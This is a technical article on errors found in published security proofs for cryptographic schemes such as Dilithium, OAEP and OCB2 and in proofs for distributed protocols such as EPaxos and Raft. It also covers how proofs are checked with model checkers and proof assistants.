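| 3 | 2⁻⁸⁴⁷ | 2⁻³⁶⁰ |
| 5 | 2⁻¹²⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁵³⁸ |

Only level 2 falls short of the old figure, but it does not need to reach it. A scheme at that level should be about as hard to break as finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash, which would take a quantum computer roughly 2⁸⁶ queries. Even after 2¹²⁸ queries, the gap in the proof adds at most 2⁻⁵⁸ to the attacker's advantage. The standard's parameters therefore still suffice. Lee (2023), a member of the team, announced this on NIST's post-quantum cryptography forum and urged everyone who had used the same technique to check their own work.

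The machine-checked part, about 6,000 lines, covers only classical attackers. EasyCrypt could not yet handle the quantum argument, so that half was again a paper proof, even though it is the more important half for a scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Barbosa and colleagues have high confidence in it because it has the same structure as the half that EasyCrypt checked. The different repair by the second team, Devevey and colleagues, also provides some support. They keep the failed attempts in the table to the end, so they had to simulate failed attempts as well as successful ones, and they constructed a simulator that does this.

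### OAEP: a proof that nobody could complete

In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way to prepare a message for encryption with RSA. They designed it to work with any trapdoor permutation *f*, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can invert. To encrypt *x*, the sender picks a random *r* and computes

*s* = *G*(*r*) ⊕ (*x* ‖ 0…0),  *t* = *H*(*s*) ⊕ *r*,  *y* = *f*(*s* ‖ *t*),

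where *G* and *H* are hash functions and ‖ joins two strings. The recipient inverts *f*, undoes the other steps and rejects the message if the zeros do not reappear. OAEP became the industry standard for RSA encryption, partly because people believed in a proof that it withstood chosen-ciphertext attacks. In such an attack the attacker wants to read one target ciphertext and can have any other ciphertext decrypted, even after seeing the target.

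In 2001 Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, pointed out that no complete proof of this had ever appeared. The reduction has to answer decryption requests without the secret. It does so by watching what the attacker asks *G* and *H*, on the theory that nobody can make a valid ciphertext without asking them for the values inside it. But the sender of the target has also used *G*, and an attacker can exploit that value without asking for it. Let the target contain *s*\*, *t*\*, *r*\* and the message *x*\*. For any Δ other than zero, set

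*s* = *s*\* ⊕ (Δ ‖ 0…0),  *t* = *t*\* ⊕ *H*(*s*\*) ⊕ *H*(*s*).

Then *H*(*s*) ⊕ *t* = *H*(*s*\*) ⊕ *t*\* = *r*\*. The new ciphertext contains the same random number as the target, and it decrypts to *x*\* ⊕ Δ, which reveals *x*\* to the attacker. The attacker has never asked for *G*(*r*\*), so the reduction cannot answer the decryption query. It therefore cannot use this attacker to invert *f*, which is the purpose of the reduction. The example is not an attack on OAEP, since the attacker finds *s*\* and *t*\* by inverting *f*. Shoup then proved that no standard reduction, which treats *f* and the attacker as black boxes, can close the gap.

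RSA-OAEP still turned out to be secure, "essentially by accident, rather than by design", in Shoup's words. Shoup sketched a proof for RSA with exponent 3, and Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues soon proved it for the other exponents. Both proofs used algebraic properties of RSA that the original argument had not mentioned. Shoup also proposed a variant, OAEP+, with a complete proof for any trapdoor permutation.

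But the new proof for RSA-OAEP is loose. A reduction is tight if it solves the hard problem with little more work than the attack it starts from. If the problem takes 2¹¹² steps and the reduction multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁵⁰, the theorem rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁶² steps, and a well-funded attacker could carry out 2⁶² steps. Boldyreva notes in *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* that the guaranteed security is not very high for practical parameters, and adds that the guarantee is even weaker than it looks because the analysis gave the attacker only one target.

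### OCB2: fourteen years with a wrong proof

OCB2 encrypts messages and protects them from tampering. Rogaway published it with a proof in 2004, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed that an attacker could forge messages after seeing the encryption of one message whose contents the attacker almost entirely knew. With more requests, the attacker could forge almost any message. Inoue and Minematsu thought at first that message contents remained private, but within weeks Iwata (2018), in *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2*, built on their work and a note by Bertram Poettering to recover them.

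The fault lies in a single hop, where the proof replaces a component of OCB2 called XEX\* with an ideal one. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that this hop has a small bound only if the scheme follows certain rules in using XEX\*, and OCB2 does not always follow them. The lemma about XEX\* is true, but the proof applied it where its conditions did not hold. On paper, this omission looks like the one in Dilithium, since in both cases the justification for a hop does not quite apply. But the missing term in Dilithium was minute, whereas an attacker could exploit the one in OCB2 almost every time.

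### SPHINCS+ and four older proofs

SPHINCS+, now standardized as SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme built entirely from hash functions. In *Security analysis of the W-OTS+ signature scheme*, Kudinov, Kiktenko and Fedorov (2020) found a flaw in the proof for one of its components, and the tight proof of SPHINCS+ used similar reasoning. Nobody had an attack, but the scheme's parameters depended on the tight bound, and without it the guaranteed level of security was lower. In 2022, Hülsing and Kudinov traced the error to the component and gave a new proof with almost the same bound in *Recovering the tight security proof of SPHINCS+*. Meijers, Barbosa and colleagues then reconstructed the new argument in EasyCrypt in *A Tight Security Proof for SPHINCS+, Formally Verified*. The tight version still depends on a conjecture about how hard one property of the hash function is to break.

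Earlier protocols fared worse. In *Errors in Computational Complexity Proofs for Protocols*, Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock (2005) examined four published works with claimed proofs, three on protocols and one on an authenticator, a component for building protocols. They found previously unreported flaws in the protocols and their proofs. Inexperience does not explain the errors, since Boyd himself co-wrote one of the four works and another was by Bellare, Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk, all leading figures in the field.

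### A fatal flaw found by a language model

In December 2025 Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev posted a preprint, *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. A SNARG is a short, quickly checked proof that a claim about a much longer computation is true. A phone could use one to check work it had handed to a server. Guan and Yogev claimed to construct SNARGs for NP, a very broad class of claims, from the single standard assumption that learning with errors (LWE), a well-studied problem about lattices, is hard to solve. Cryptographers had long wanted such a result.

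*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes how researchers used an internal Google model to review the preprint. Their prompt told the model to write a review, check its own findings for mistakes, revise the review, and then repeat the cycle, because just asking whether a proof is right tends to produce superficial or invented criticism.

The final review revealed a mismatch between a definition and the construction meant to satisfy it. The construction uses random choices to condense a long proof into a short digest, which Guan and Yogev call a shadow. The definition requires two valid proofs that agree on the part under inspection to have the same shadow for every random choice, but the construction achieved this only for nearly every choice. This broke the security argument, because a cheating prover could search for an exception and use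 it to prove a false statement.

Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, two experts, checked the finding independently and confirmed that the flaw was fatal. They also said that the review included less relevant complaints. Guan and Yogev accepted the finding and later co-wrote the account of it. The preprint has since gone through eight revisions and is now titled *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025). It now assumes a special kind of commitment scheme in addition to LWE, and Guan and Yogev can construct that scheme only from strong assumptions.

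Both this error and the one in Dilithium's proof came from treating "almost the same" as "the same". The consequences differed because the attackers control different things. Dilithium's signer picks the commitments at random and keeps the failed ones secret, so the attacker can find one only by chance. The cheating prover can search for a bad random choice and then use it. If a proof relies on two games being identical, or on a property always holding, it is worth checking whether this is exactly true and, if not, who chooses the exceptions.

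One success does not show how good the method is. In *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, a commentary on the case, the security firm zkSecurity asks how reliably the method would work on a large sample of papers and how often it would raise a false alarm. AI models can also attack the schemes themselves. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) reports that, in tests on schemes with no known practical attack, five models broke 14 at full strength. Most of these breaks exploited vague specifications or faulty reference code, but two of the schemes had real design flaws that apparently nobody had published. One of them, SpoC, had been a candidate in a NIST competition, and two models independently found a way to recover its key.

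People can find gaps just as quickly when a result gets their attention. In August 2026 Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely tied to LWE, which would have threatened much of the cryptography meant to replace RSA. The claimed attack, like a security proof, depended on a chain of lemmas. According to *Beyond LWE* (2026), Daniel Apon found a gap in the third lemma within days, and a one-page counterexample followed. Nine days after the announcement, three other researchers published a proof that the method could not work as described, with the proof's main bound formalized in Lean. By contrast, the Dilithium gap had lasted eleven years, in a routine step of a proof that seemed to confirm what everyone expected.

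### Who found the gaps, and what became of the schemes

| Proof | Who found the gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lyubashevsky's signatures (2012) | A team using a proof assistant; another team, apparently by hand | Repaired at no cost: the old bound still holds |
| Dilithium (2018) | The same two teams | Weaker bound, same parameters |
| SPHINCS+ | People | New proof with almost the same bound, later machine-checked |
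| OAEP | A person | No general proof of the standard kind is possible; RSA-OAEP has a new but loose one |
| OCB2 | People | Scheme broken |
| The four works examined by Choo and colleagues | People | Flaws in the protocols as well as the proofs |
| SNARGs from LWE | An AI model; two experts confirmed it | Main result withdrawn |

People, rather than machine checks, found every gap in this table where the scheme itself was broken. This doesn't show that machine checks find only harmless errors, because the two kinds of cases are selected differently. Mechanizing a proof takes a lot of work, so researchers tend to choose important schemes that have already withstood years of attempted attacks, whereas people looking for attacks publish when they succeed. The table also can't be used to estimate how common errors are, since every proof in it was chosen because it had an error.

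The size of a gap is a poor guide to its consequences. In these cases, nobody could be sure which outcome to expect until someone supplied the missing bound or found an attack. Anyone who depends on a scheme and learns of a gap in its proof should therefore treat the theorem as unproved until someone repairs the gap, even if it looks like a technicality. This doesn't necessarily mean abandoning the scheme, which would have been an expensive overreaction for RSA-OAEP and Dilithium.

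### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on cryptography, have criticized the field's use of proofs since 2004 in a series of papers with titles beginning "Another Look". They object that an alarming number of security proofs are wrong, including some by prominent researchers, and they blame pressure to publish, conference deadlines and hurried refereeing. They argue that correct proofs can mislead too. Some assume that a contrived problem is hard, when solving it is hardly different from breaking the scheme. Others are so loose that they guarantee nothing at the key sizes in use, yet people choose keys as if the proofs were tight. Koblitz and Menezes would like cryptographers to stop using the terms "proof of security" and "provable security" and to rely more on old-fashioned attempts to break schemes, though they do not oppose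 proofs as such.

They also warn that designers may drop a safeguard because the proof does not seem to need it. Menezes had found an example in 2005 in HMQV, a key-agreement protocol that Krawczyk had designed without a check on public keys that its predecessor required. Menezes showed that the proof was flawed and that without the check an attacker could sometimes recover a long-term secret key. Krawczyk corrected the proof and restored checks where they turned out to be necessary.

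Some cryptographers reacted sharply. Oded Goldreich replied in a 2006 essay, *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, that the criticism rested on philosophical errors and on misconceptions about what theoretical research in the field had achieved. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory a year later, arguing that theorists and practitioners both often misunderstand what a proof means for a system in use. Bellare, Rogaway and Halevi shared the worry about unchecked proofs but proposed making proofs easier to check. Shoup had already offered a modest defence of proofs in the random oracle model in the paper on OAEP. Shoup wrote that such a proof does not necessarily imply anything about the real world, but that designing schemes to have one seems to be good engineering when the alternatives are impractical.

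Koblitz and Menezes have a strong case on the facts. OCB2 became an international standard with a wrong proof, and the guarantee for RSA-OAEP is as weak at practical key sizes as they say such guarantees can be. Their remedy is less convincing, because OCB2 was also open to old-fashioned cryptanalysis for fourteen years before the attack appeared, and Inoue and Minematsu write that researchers had studied it extensively. The attack exploited the same place where the proof broke the rules for XEX\*. Slides by Minematsu locate the error in the chain of games, at the step that treats OCB2 as a way of using XEX\*. Someone who checked the conditions of the lemma behind that step in 2004 would have had a good chance of finding the attack, and EasyCrypt would have required the check. For Dilithium, the reduction also provided a figure that cryptanalysis could not, for how much security the error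 could remove at each security level, and this gave a reason to leave the standard's parameters unchanged.

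## Checking the argument: consensus, clock synchronization and other distributed protocols

Proofs about distributed protocols tend to fail at a single step of an invariant argument, in a state the author did not picture, much as reductions tend to fail at a single game hop. These protocols make a group of machines behave like one reliable machine. In the basic problem, consensus, machines propose values, and all those that keep working must settle on the same one. Protocols that tolerate only crashes typically need 2*f* + 1 machines to survive *f* crashes. Others tolerate *f* Byzantine faults, in which a faulty machine may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different machines, and typically need 3*f* + 1 machines.

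Even a crash can make agreement difficult. Suppose three machines propose 0, 0 and 1, and the third crashes while sending its proposal, so that the first machine receives it but the second does not. The two remaining machines have different information but must reach the same decision. They also can't tell whether the third machine has crashed or is just slow, so they can't safely wait for it.

An invariant proof has to check every kind of step against every part of the invariant. With ten kinds of step and twenty parts, there are 200 cases. Most are obvious, and paper proofs usually include only the interesting ones. The errors are often in cases that looked obvious because the order of events that causes trouble is rare. For example, a message from an abandoned attempt may arrive after the attempt that replaced it, or a machine may vote, crash, restart with no memory of its vote and then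 vote for something else. Tests rarely produce such sequences either.

### Clock synchronization

An aircraft's flight-control computers work in groups and vote on each command, so that one faulty computer can't steer the aircraft. They must be synchronized for this to work. In one test flight of an experimental F-16 whose three computers ran without synchronization, each computer declared the others faulty. The aircraft flew home on a single computer, although no hardware had failed.

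Averaging the clocks is not enough if one of them is faulty. Suppose A's clock shows 2:00 and C's shows 2:01, while B's faulty clock shows 1:58 to A and 2:03 to C. If each takes the average of the three times it sees, A moves back to 1:59:40 and C moves forward to 2:01:20. The gap between the two good clocks has grown from 60 seconds to 100.

In 1985 Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith published an algorithm that prevents this, with a proof. Each machine periodically measures how far every other clock is from its own, replaces any difference larger than a limit Δ with zero, and adjusts its clock by the average. Let δ be the largest gap allowed between good clocks, and ε the largest error in reading a good clock. Two good machines can disagree by at most 2ε about a third good clock, and by at most δ + 2Δ about a faulty one. With *n* machines, *m* of them faulty, their averages therefore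 differ by at most

[(*n* − *m*)2ε + *m*(δ + 2Δ)] / *n*.

The clocks stay within δ of each other if this is no more than δ, which means that

δ ≥ 2ε + 2*m*Δ/(*n* − *m*).

The limit Δ must also be at least δ + ε, or machines would ignore good clocks. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is greater than 3*m*, so it takes four clocks to tolerate one faulty clock.

This sketch leaves out that clocks drift between adjustments and that machines do not adjust them at the same instant. Lamport and Melliar-Smith handled these details in an unusually careful proof, but simplified the calculations by neglecting very small terms. Rushby and von Henke (1989), in *Formal Verification of a Fault Tolerant Clock Synchronization Algorithm*, redid the proof in EHDM, an early verification system. They found flaws in the main theorem and in four of its five lemmas. As far as they knew, no reader had noticed any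 of these flaws since the proof was published.

The flaw in the main theorem is easy to see once pointed out. The proof uses induction to argue that if the gap is less than δ in one period, it is less than δ in the next. But the inductive step showed only that the next gap is *approximately* less than δ, so the following step starts from an unproved assumption. The clocks in one experimental system adjusted about every tenth of a second, which makes over 340,000 periods in a ten-hour flight. If each period added one nanosecond of excess and nothing offset it, the total would exceed the system's whole allowance of 271 microseconds with one faulty clock.

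Rushby and von Henke repaired the induction by keeping every small term. With ρ for the maximum rate of drift, *R* for the length of a period, *S* for the time spent synchronizing and Σ for the largest adjustment, the requirement on δ became

δ ≥ 2(ε + ρ*S*) + 2*m*Δ/(*n* − *m*) + *n*ρ*R*/(*n* − *m*) + *n*ρΣ/(*n* − *m*) + ρΔ.

In the experimental system, the terms containing ρ total about two microseconds. The exact version was simpler to work with than the approximate one.

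Other repairs concerned how long a clock must keep good time. The original Lemma 2, about how far a good clock can drift, was false as stated. The new version applies only to readings within the interval in which the clock is assumed to be good. The assumptions define that interval as running from the start of operation to the end of the period in question, as shown on the machine's adjusted clock. The algorithm survived, but the changes to its assumptions and parameters altered what it requires of the hardware. This matters because, as Rushby and von Henke explain in *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (1993), an assumption about how accurately machines can read each other's clocks becomes a specification for whoever builds the circuit.

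The first version of the mechanization took a little over one person-month, and the finished one contained just under 200 proofs. It too had a flaw, because its definition of a good clock used "less than" where it needed "at most". Bill Young, who repeated the work in another system, pointed out that no clock could meet the definition if the permitted drift was zero.

Rushby and von Henke wrote that they believed in the algorithm because working with the theorem prover had forced them to understand it, not because the prover had accepted it. They considered their main contribution to be a new paper proof, extracted from the formal one, for others to read. This is a good answer to De Millo and colleagues, because here formal verification produced a better proof for the social process they described.

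### Egalitarian Paxos: one number where two are needed

In clock synchronization, only the proof and some parameters needed repair, but Egalitarian Paxos (EPaxos) had an error that could make machines disagree. Iulian Moraru, David Andersen and Michael Kaminsky published the protocol in 2013 as a way to keep copies of a database identical without a leader. Any machine can accept a command from a user and coordinate agreement on its dependencies, the commands that must run before it. Commands that don't affect each other can run in any order. The original paper has over 500 citations, and several later protocols build on it.

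If a coordinator seems to have crashed, another machine takes over its command under a higher ballot number, an idea EPaxos borrows from Lamport's consensus protocol, Paxos. The new coordinator asks a majority of machines to join its ballot. Each machine that joins promises to ignore lower ballots and reports its last vote. The new coordinator must then propose the reported value with the highest ballot number. This rule protects earlier decisions, because any majority that has already decided on a value shares at least one machine with the new majority, and that machine will report the value.

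Each machine therefore needs to store both the last ballot it joined and the last ballot in which it voted. Sutra (2019) pointed out in *On the correctness of Egalitarian Paxos* that EPaxos's published specification and code kept only the first, so a machine that voted in ballot 1 and then joined ballot 3 looks as if it had voted in ballot 3.

Sutra constructed a run in which this leads to a wrong decision. There are three machines, so any two form a majority. Machine 3 proposes command *c*₁ and machine 1 proposes *c*₂, and the order of the two commands matters. The machines must agree on the dependencies of *c*₂.

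| Ballot | What happens | Records for *c*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Machine 1 proposes *c*₂ with no dependencies. Machine 3 already knows *c*₁ and replies that *c*₂ should depend on it. | No decision yet |
| 1 | Machine 3 takes over *c*₂ after contacting machine 2, votes for the dependency on *c*₁, and gets no further. | Machine 3: *c*₁, ballot 1 |
| 2 | Machine 2 takes over with machine 1. Both vote for no dependencies. They are a majority, so this decision should be final. | Machines 1 and 2: none, ballot 2 |
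| 3 | Machine 1 starts another attempt. Machine 3 joins it and overwrites its only ballot number. Nobody votes. | Machine 3: *c*₁, now marked ballot 3 |
| 4 | Machine 1 tries again with machine 3. It compares its own record, from ballot 2, with machine 3's, marked ballot 3, and picks the second. Both vote for it. | Machines 1 and 3: *c*₁, ballot 4 |

Machine 2 now commits *c*₂ with no dependencies, and machine 1 commits it with a dependency on *c*₁. Suppose an account contains £100, *c*₁ adds £10 and *c*₂ doubles the balance. A machine that runs *c*₁ first ends up with £220, and one that runs *c*₂ first ends up with £210. With a second variable, machine 3 would have reported in ballot 4 that its last vote was in ballot 1. Machine 1 would then have kept the decision from ballot 2.

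### Why a formal specification did not help

Moraru's 2014 thesis included a specification of EPaxos in TLA+, a formal language for describing systems. In the original paper's pseudocode, machines report the most recent ballot in which they accepted a value, which seems to have been right. The TLA+ specification and the code both contained the same mistake on this point, so comparing them would not have exposed it.

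The model checker for TLA+ can search a specification for violations, but Sutra's run has 24 steps and lies in a set of states too large to search in a reasonable time. Sutra found the error by studying how the protocol recovers from failures, then added a counter to the specification that forced the model checker to follow this one run. The tool could then confirm what Sutra already suspected, that the run was possible and that the machines ended in disagreement.

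Ryabinin, Gotsman and Sutra (2025) object in *Making Democracy Work* that the paper proofs do not refer to the actual pseudocode and often make claims without enough justification. The TLA+ specification also left out part of the recovery procedure, and the code did not match any of the published descriptions. Verifying any one of these would therefore have shown little about the others.

Adding the second variable fixes a simple version of EPaxos, but not the full version that made the protocol attractive. In the full version, a coordinator can commit a command after a single round of messages if enough machines, called a fast quorum, agree on its dependencies. If the coordinator then stops responding, its replacement has only some of the votes and must work out whether the command might already be committed.

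Suppose there are five machines and a fast quorum is four. The replacement hears from three machines, two of which voted for the same dependencies. The two that haven't replied might have voted the same way, which would make four. To be safe, the replacement could treat the command as committed. But the command may never have been committed, and the third machine may meanwhile have committed a conflicting command that doesn't list it as a dependency. Then neither command depends on the other, so different machines can run them in different orders.

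In such cases, EPaxos asks machines to accept the suspected dependencies tentatively. Ryabinin and colleagues found it unclear whether a tentative vote should update the second ballot variable. They also found a new error in this procedure. Two attempts to recover the same command with different dependencies can each get votes from some of the machines, but neither gets enough, and the recovery then waits forever.

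Their corrected protocol, EPaxos\*, instead has the replacement check whether any replica has seen a conflicting command that rules out the suspected decision. They prove the protocol correct line by line against its pseudocode and supply a TLA+ specification. The proof is much better than the old ones, but it is still a paper proof of a complicated recovery procedure.

### Zyzzyva, FaB, Chord and Raft

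Other well-known protocols had errors that lasted for years. *Errors found in distributed protocols* (dranov, 2021) is a public list of such errors on GitHub. Two of its entries come from a 2017 paper by Ittai Abraham and colleagues on Zyzzyva and FaB Paxos, which both tolerate Byzantine faults and became known for their speed. Zyzzyva, from 2007, could violate safety, so that correct machines reached different decisions. FaB, from 2005, could get stuck. Four machines and one or two changes of leader are enough to show these errors, and the trouble starts with the first decision. Three of the protocols' designers, Lorenzo Alvisi, Ramakrishna Kotla and Jean-Philippe Martin, co-wrote the paper that corrected them.

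Chord, from 2001, arranges machines in a ring so that any of them can find where a piece of data is stored. Machines constantly join and leave, and the ring is supposed to repair itself eventually. Pamela Zave modelled it in Alloy, a tool that searches small systems exhaustively, and reported in 2012 that no published version was correct. Some badly timed arrivals and failures leave a ring that never recovers. Wanner, Chuat and Perrig write in *A Formally Verified Protocol for Log Replication with Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020) that model checking refuted all of Chord's hand-proved properties. Zave published a corrected version with a proof in 2017.

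Raft is a consensus protocol that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout designed to be easy to understand. Ongaro's 2014 thesis gives a simple way to change which machines belong to the group, by adding or removing one at a time. The reasoning is that a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one always share a machine. With four machines a majority is three, and with five it is also three. Since 3 + 3 is more than 5, the two majorities overlap. But this compares each group only with the one it directly replaces:

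1. Machine 1 leads a group of four and starts to add machine 5. Only machines 1 and 5 learn of the new group before machine 1 loses contact with the rest.
2. Machines 2, 3 and 4 elect machine 2, which knows only the group of four. It removes machine 1, leaving a group of three. Machines 2 and 3 store this change, and as a majority of three they make it final.
3. Machine 1 returns, still working with a group of five. Machine 4 has not yet heard of the removal and votes for it, as does machine 5. With its own vote, machine 1 has three votes out of five and becomes leader. It can now overwrite the change that machines 2 and 3 made final.

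The groups of five and three each differ from the original by one machine, but they differ from each other by two. A majority is three machines in the larger group and two in the smaller, so with only five machines in total, the two majorities can have no machine in common. Two students, Brandon Amos and Huanchen Zhang, found the problem in 2015 while trying to formalize this part of Raft for a course. The fix requires a new leader to complete an ordinary decision before it changes the group. In the example, machine 4 would then have stored something newer than anything on machine 1, and so would not vote for machine 1.

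Ongaro's thesis included a detailed proof and a TLA+ specification of Raft's core, but neither covered changes to which servers belong to the cluster. An implementation can also have bugs that the protocol doesn't, such as those that Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* analyses.

### Two flaws caught before publication

Wanner and colleagues found errors in their own protocol, Logres, before publishing it. Logres lets a group of servers maintain a shared log, such as the public record of certificates that browsers consult. Each server proposes entries in its own instance of a consensus procedure, which runs in parallel with the others. A server that receives a proposal signs it and passes it on. In round *r*, servers ignore any proposal with fewer than *r* signatures. If at most *f* servers are faulty and there are *f* + 1 rounds, a proposal that first appears in the last round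 needs *f* + 1 signatures. At least one must come from a correct server, which would already have shared the proposal with the others.

Wanner and colleagues had a pen-and-paper argument for an earlier version, and believed it. When they redid the argument in Isabelle, the proof assistant rejected some of the steps, and this led them to two attacks:

- Signatures did not state which instance they belonged to. An attacker could copy genuine signatures from one instance into another and so prevent the servers from producing a valid log. The repair adds the name of the proposing server to what each server signs.
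- An attacker could make some servers leave the consensus phase too early, which could also prevent a valid log.

The first repair adds a name to a message, as Lowe's repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol did. The model took only about 300 lines and the proofs about 1,000. The protocol's deliberately simple design helped keep them short. It has no leader elections, and it assumes that messages between correct servers always arrive in time, which rules out many of the awkward orders of events that caused problems in EPaxos and Raft.

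This is the clearest case here of a proof assistant finding that a protocol was broken after its designers had accepted a paper argument. But the argument had not been peer reviewed, so the case is better evidence of what designers miss than of what referees miss.

### What the errata list supports

In May 2024, dranov's list of errors in distributed protocols had 23 entries on 20 protocols. It leaves out bugs in code. Each entry lists the property that the error violates, but not how the error was found. Five entries cite attempts to model or verify the protocol formally.

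| Property violated | Entries | From formal modelling or verification | By hand, or method unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 12 | 2: Pastry, and Raft's one-at-a-time changes | 10 |
| Liveness only | 7 | 1: Chord | 6 |
| Both | 4 | 2: the FutureBus+ standard, and an algorithm for transactional memory | 2 |

The first row includes an error in Generalised Paxos that lets machines accept commands nobody proposed. dranov lists this error separately, as a violation of "non-triviality".

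The entries also don't record whether a proof existed. At least eight of the protocols had published proofs of some kind: Chord, Generalised Paxos, FaB, Zyzzyva, EPaxos, CAESAR, Sync HotStuff and Gasper. They account for nine entries, and Chord is the only one of the eight in the third column.

Only one of the 23 entries is clearly an error that a paper proof had accepted and mechanization caught, and it counts only if searching a model is mechanization. Two others might qualify. Raft's method for changing the group had a published argument but not a full proof, and it is unclear whether any proof covered the faulty version of the transactional memory algorithm. None of the 23 is a clear case of someone redoing a complete published proof in a proof assistant and finding that the protocol was broken.

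That is weak support for a popular claim, but the list is a poor test of it. The list omits the clock synchronization proof, because the algorithm itself was not broken, and Logres, because its designers fixed it before publication. If mechanization mainly finds repairable proofs and unpublished mistakes, a list of broken protocols will miss most of what it finds. The list also can't show how often careful readers found nothing wrong with a protocol, or how few of these protocols anyone had tried to mechanize.

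The list is more useful as a guide to where errors occur. At least nine of the entries concern something added to the basic agreement procedure: recovery after a crash, changes to the group, clearing out old data, or an optimization. Three of these come from one 2017 study of machines that restart without their stored memory. These additions are also the parts that a proof is most likely to leave out. Anyone assessing a consensus protocol should check whether the proof covers them, and whether it covers the version that will run. Microsoft's CCF, for example, uses a version of Raft changed so much that Raft's original proof can no longer be relied on.

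### Safety without liveness

Eleven of the 23 errors affect liveness, which a machine-checked proof may not cover. Liveness is harder to prove because it depends on assumptions about timing. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson showed in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that consensus will finish. Proofs of liveness therefore usually assume that, after some point, messages arrive within a fixed time. They also have to show that machines never wait for each other forever, as can happen in EPaxos's recovery.

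Lamport describes the limits of such a proof in *Mechanically Checked Safety Proof of a Byzantine Paxos Algorithm*. The algorithm generalizes the consensus core of PBFT, the best-known practical protocol for Byzantine faults. A proof system checked the safety proof except for a few simple facts about finite sets. Lamport and his collaborators did not even state the algorithm's liveness properties formally. They used a model checker to catch simple mistakes, but it could not handle models large enough to give any confidence that the algorithm was correct.

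Wanner and colleagues noted in 2020 that another machine-checked proof for PBFT and a large one for Raft had also left out liveness. A protocol in which no machine ever decides anything would satisfy the usual safety property, because no two machines would disagree. Never reaching a decision could be as bad as a wrong decision for a flight computer or a payment system, so readers should check whether a consensus protocol's machine-checked proof covers both safety and liveness.

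## Mechanizing a proof: choice of tool, steps and cost

Anyone who wants more assurance than a paper proof gives has to choose a tool, and each tool can expose only certain errors. Lowe's model checker found an attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol in minutes, but it could not have found the error in Dilithium's proof, which was a missing term in a probability bound. EasyCrypt makes its user account for that term, but it does not produce an attack when a proof gets stuck.

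| Tools | What they can reveal | What they can miss or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkers: TLC (for TLA+), Alloy | A violation in a small system, with the steps that lead to it | Violations that need more machines, messages or steps than the search allows |
| Symbolic provers: ProVerif, Tamarin | Attacks that bypass the cryptography, or a proof that there are none in any number of sessions | Weaknesses in the cryptography itself, and how likely an attack is to succeed |
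| Automated tool for reductions: CryptoVerif | A bound on the attacker's chance of success, if its built-in game changes are enough to prove one | Arguments that need anything else |
| Proof assistant for reductions: EasyCrypt | A false or missing step in almost any game-hopping proof | Whether a stuck step is false or just hard |
| General proof assistants: Isabelle, Rocq, Lean | A false or missing step in any mathematical argument | Whether a stuck step is false or just hard |

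A search limited to a few sessions can miss attacks, because some protocols are secure with up to *N* sessions and insecure with more. ProVerif and Tamarin can cover any number of sessions, but they may never finish, because no program can decide whether every protocol is secure in that setting. ProVerif overestimates what the attacker can learn, which makes it faster but sometimes leads it to report an impossible attack. Tamarin lets users inspect and guide an unfinished proof. In their survey of tools, Barbosa and colleagues report that TLS 1.3 took ProVerif about an hour and Tamarin about a week and 100 GB of memory, but they warn against reading much into such comparisons. As of 2021, neither tool handled privacy well. Showing that a voting system keeps votes secret requires proving that an attacker can't tell an election from the same election with two votes swapped, and the only automatic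 method for unlimited sessions was too strict for this.

CryptoVerif can find a chain of game hops by itself and works well for key exchange. But as Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShannonProver*, it needs heavy guidance to handle a new kind of reduction or reasoning about a scheme's mathematics, if it can handle them at all. EasyCrypt can express such arguments, but the user has to write every step. Lean has far more users and libraries, but reductions in Lean need a library for programs that make random choices. VCVio is a promising one, but its core definitions still change often.

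### Searching before proving

A search for counterexamples should come first whenever the bad outcome could occur in a small system, especially while the design is still changing. The search needs a formal description of the protocol and its goal, but the proof needs one anyway, and trying to prove a broken protocol correct can waste weeks. Microsoft's engineers used the model checker TLC on CCF, a platform for cloud applications. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) report in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* that TLC took four seconds to find a 12-step run in which a client reads out-of-date data. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because some counterexamples are too long for an ordinary search to reach, such as the 24-step run that broke EPaxos.

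Reductions rarely allow a search of the whole scheme, but one can often test a single lemma. A few lines of code could have checked the four tables in the toy version of Dilithium's signing loop and refuted the claim that two games were identical. In March 2022, Bernstein posted a paper on decoding a family of error-correcting codes. The paper included a lemma he had not tested. Five months later a reader, Hovav Shacham, asked about one step, and the lemma turned out to be easy to disprove. Bernstein found a longer proof of the main theorem and later checked it with two proof assistants.

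### The order of work

1. Fix the definitions. Paper notation leaves open many choices that a formal language does not, such as which random numbers a probability refers to.
2. State the theorem before proving anything, and compare it with the paper's version line by line. Bernstein adjusted his formal statements to bring them closer to the text, so that readers could make the same comparison.
3. Test the model. Check that honest parties can complete a normal run. If the handshake can never finish, "the attacker never learns the key of a finished session" is true but worthless. Then remove a defence and see whether the tool finds the attack that the defence prevents. In the repaired Needham-Schroeder protocol, this means deleting Bob's name from the second message. If no attack appears, the intruder in the model is too weak.
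4. Prove. Derive the main theorem from lemmas that are still unproved, to see whether they are enough, and then start with the hardest lemma, because it is the one most likely to show that the plan is wrong.

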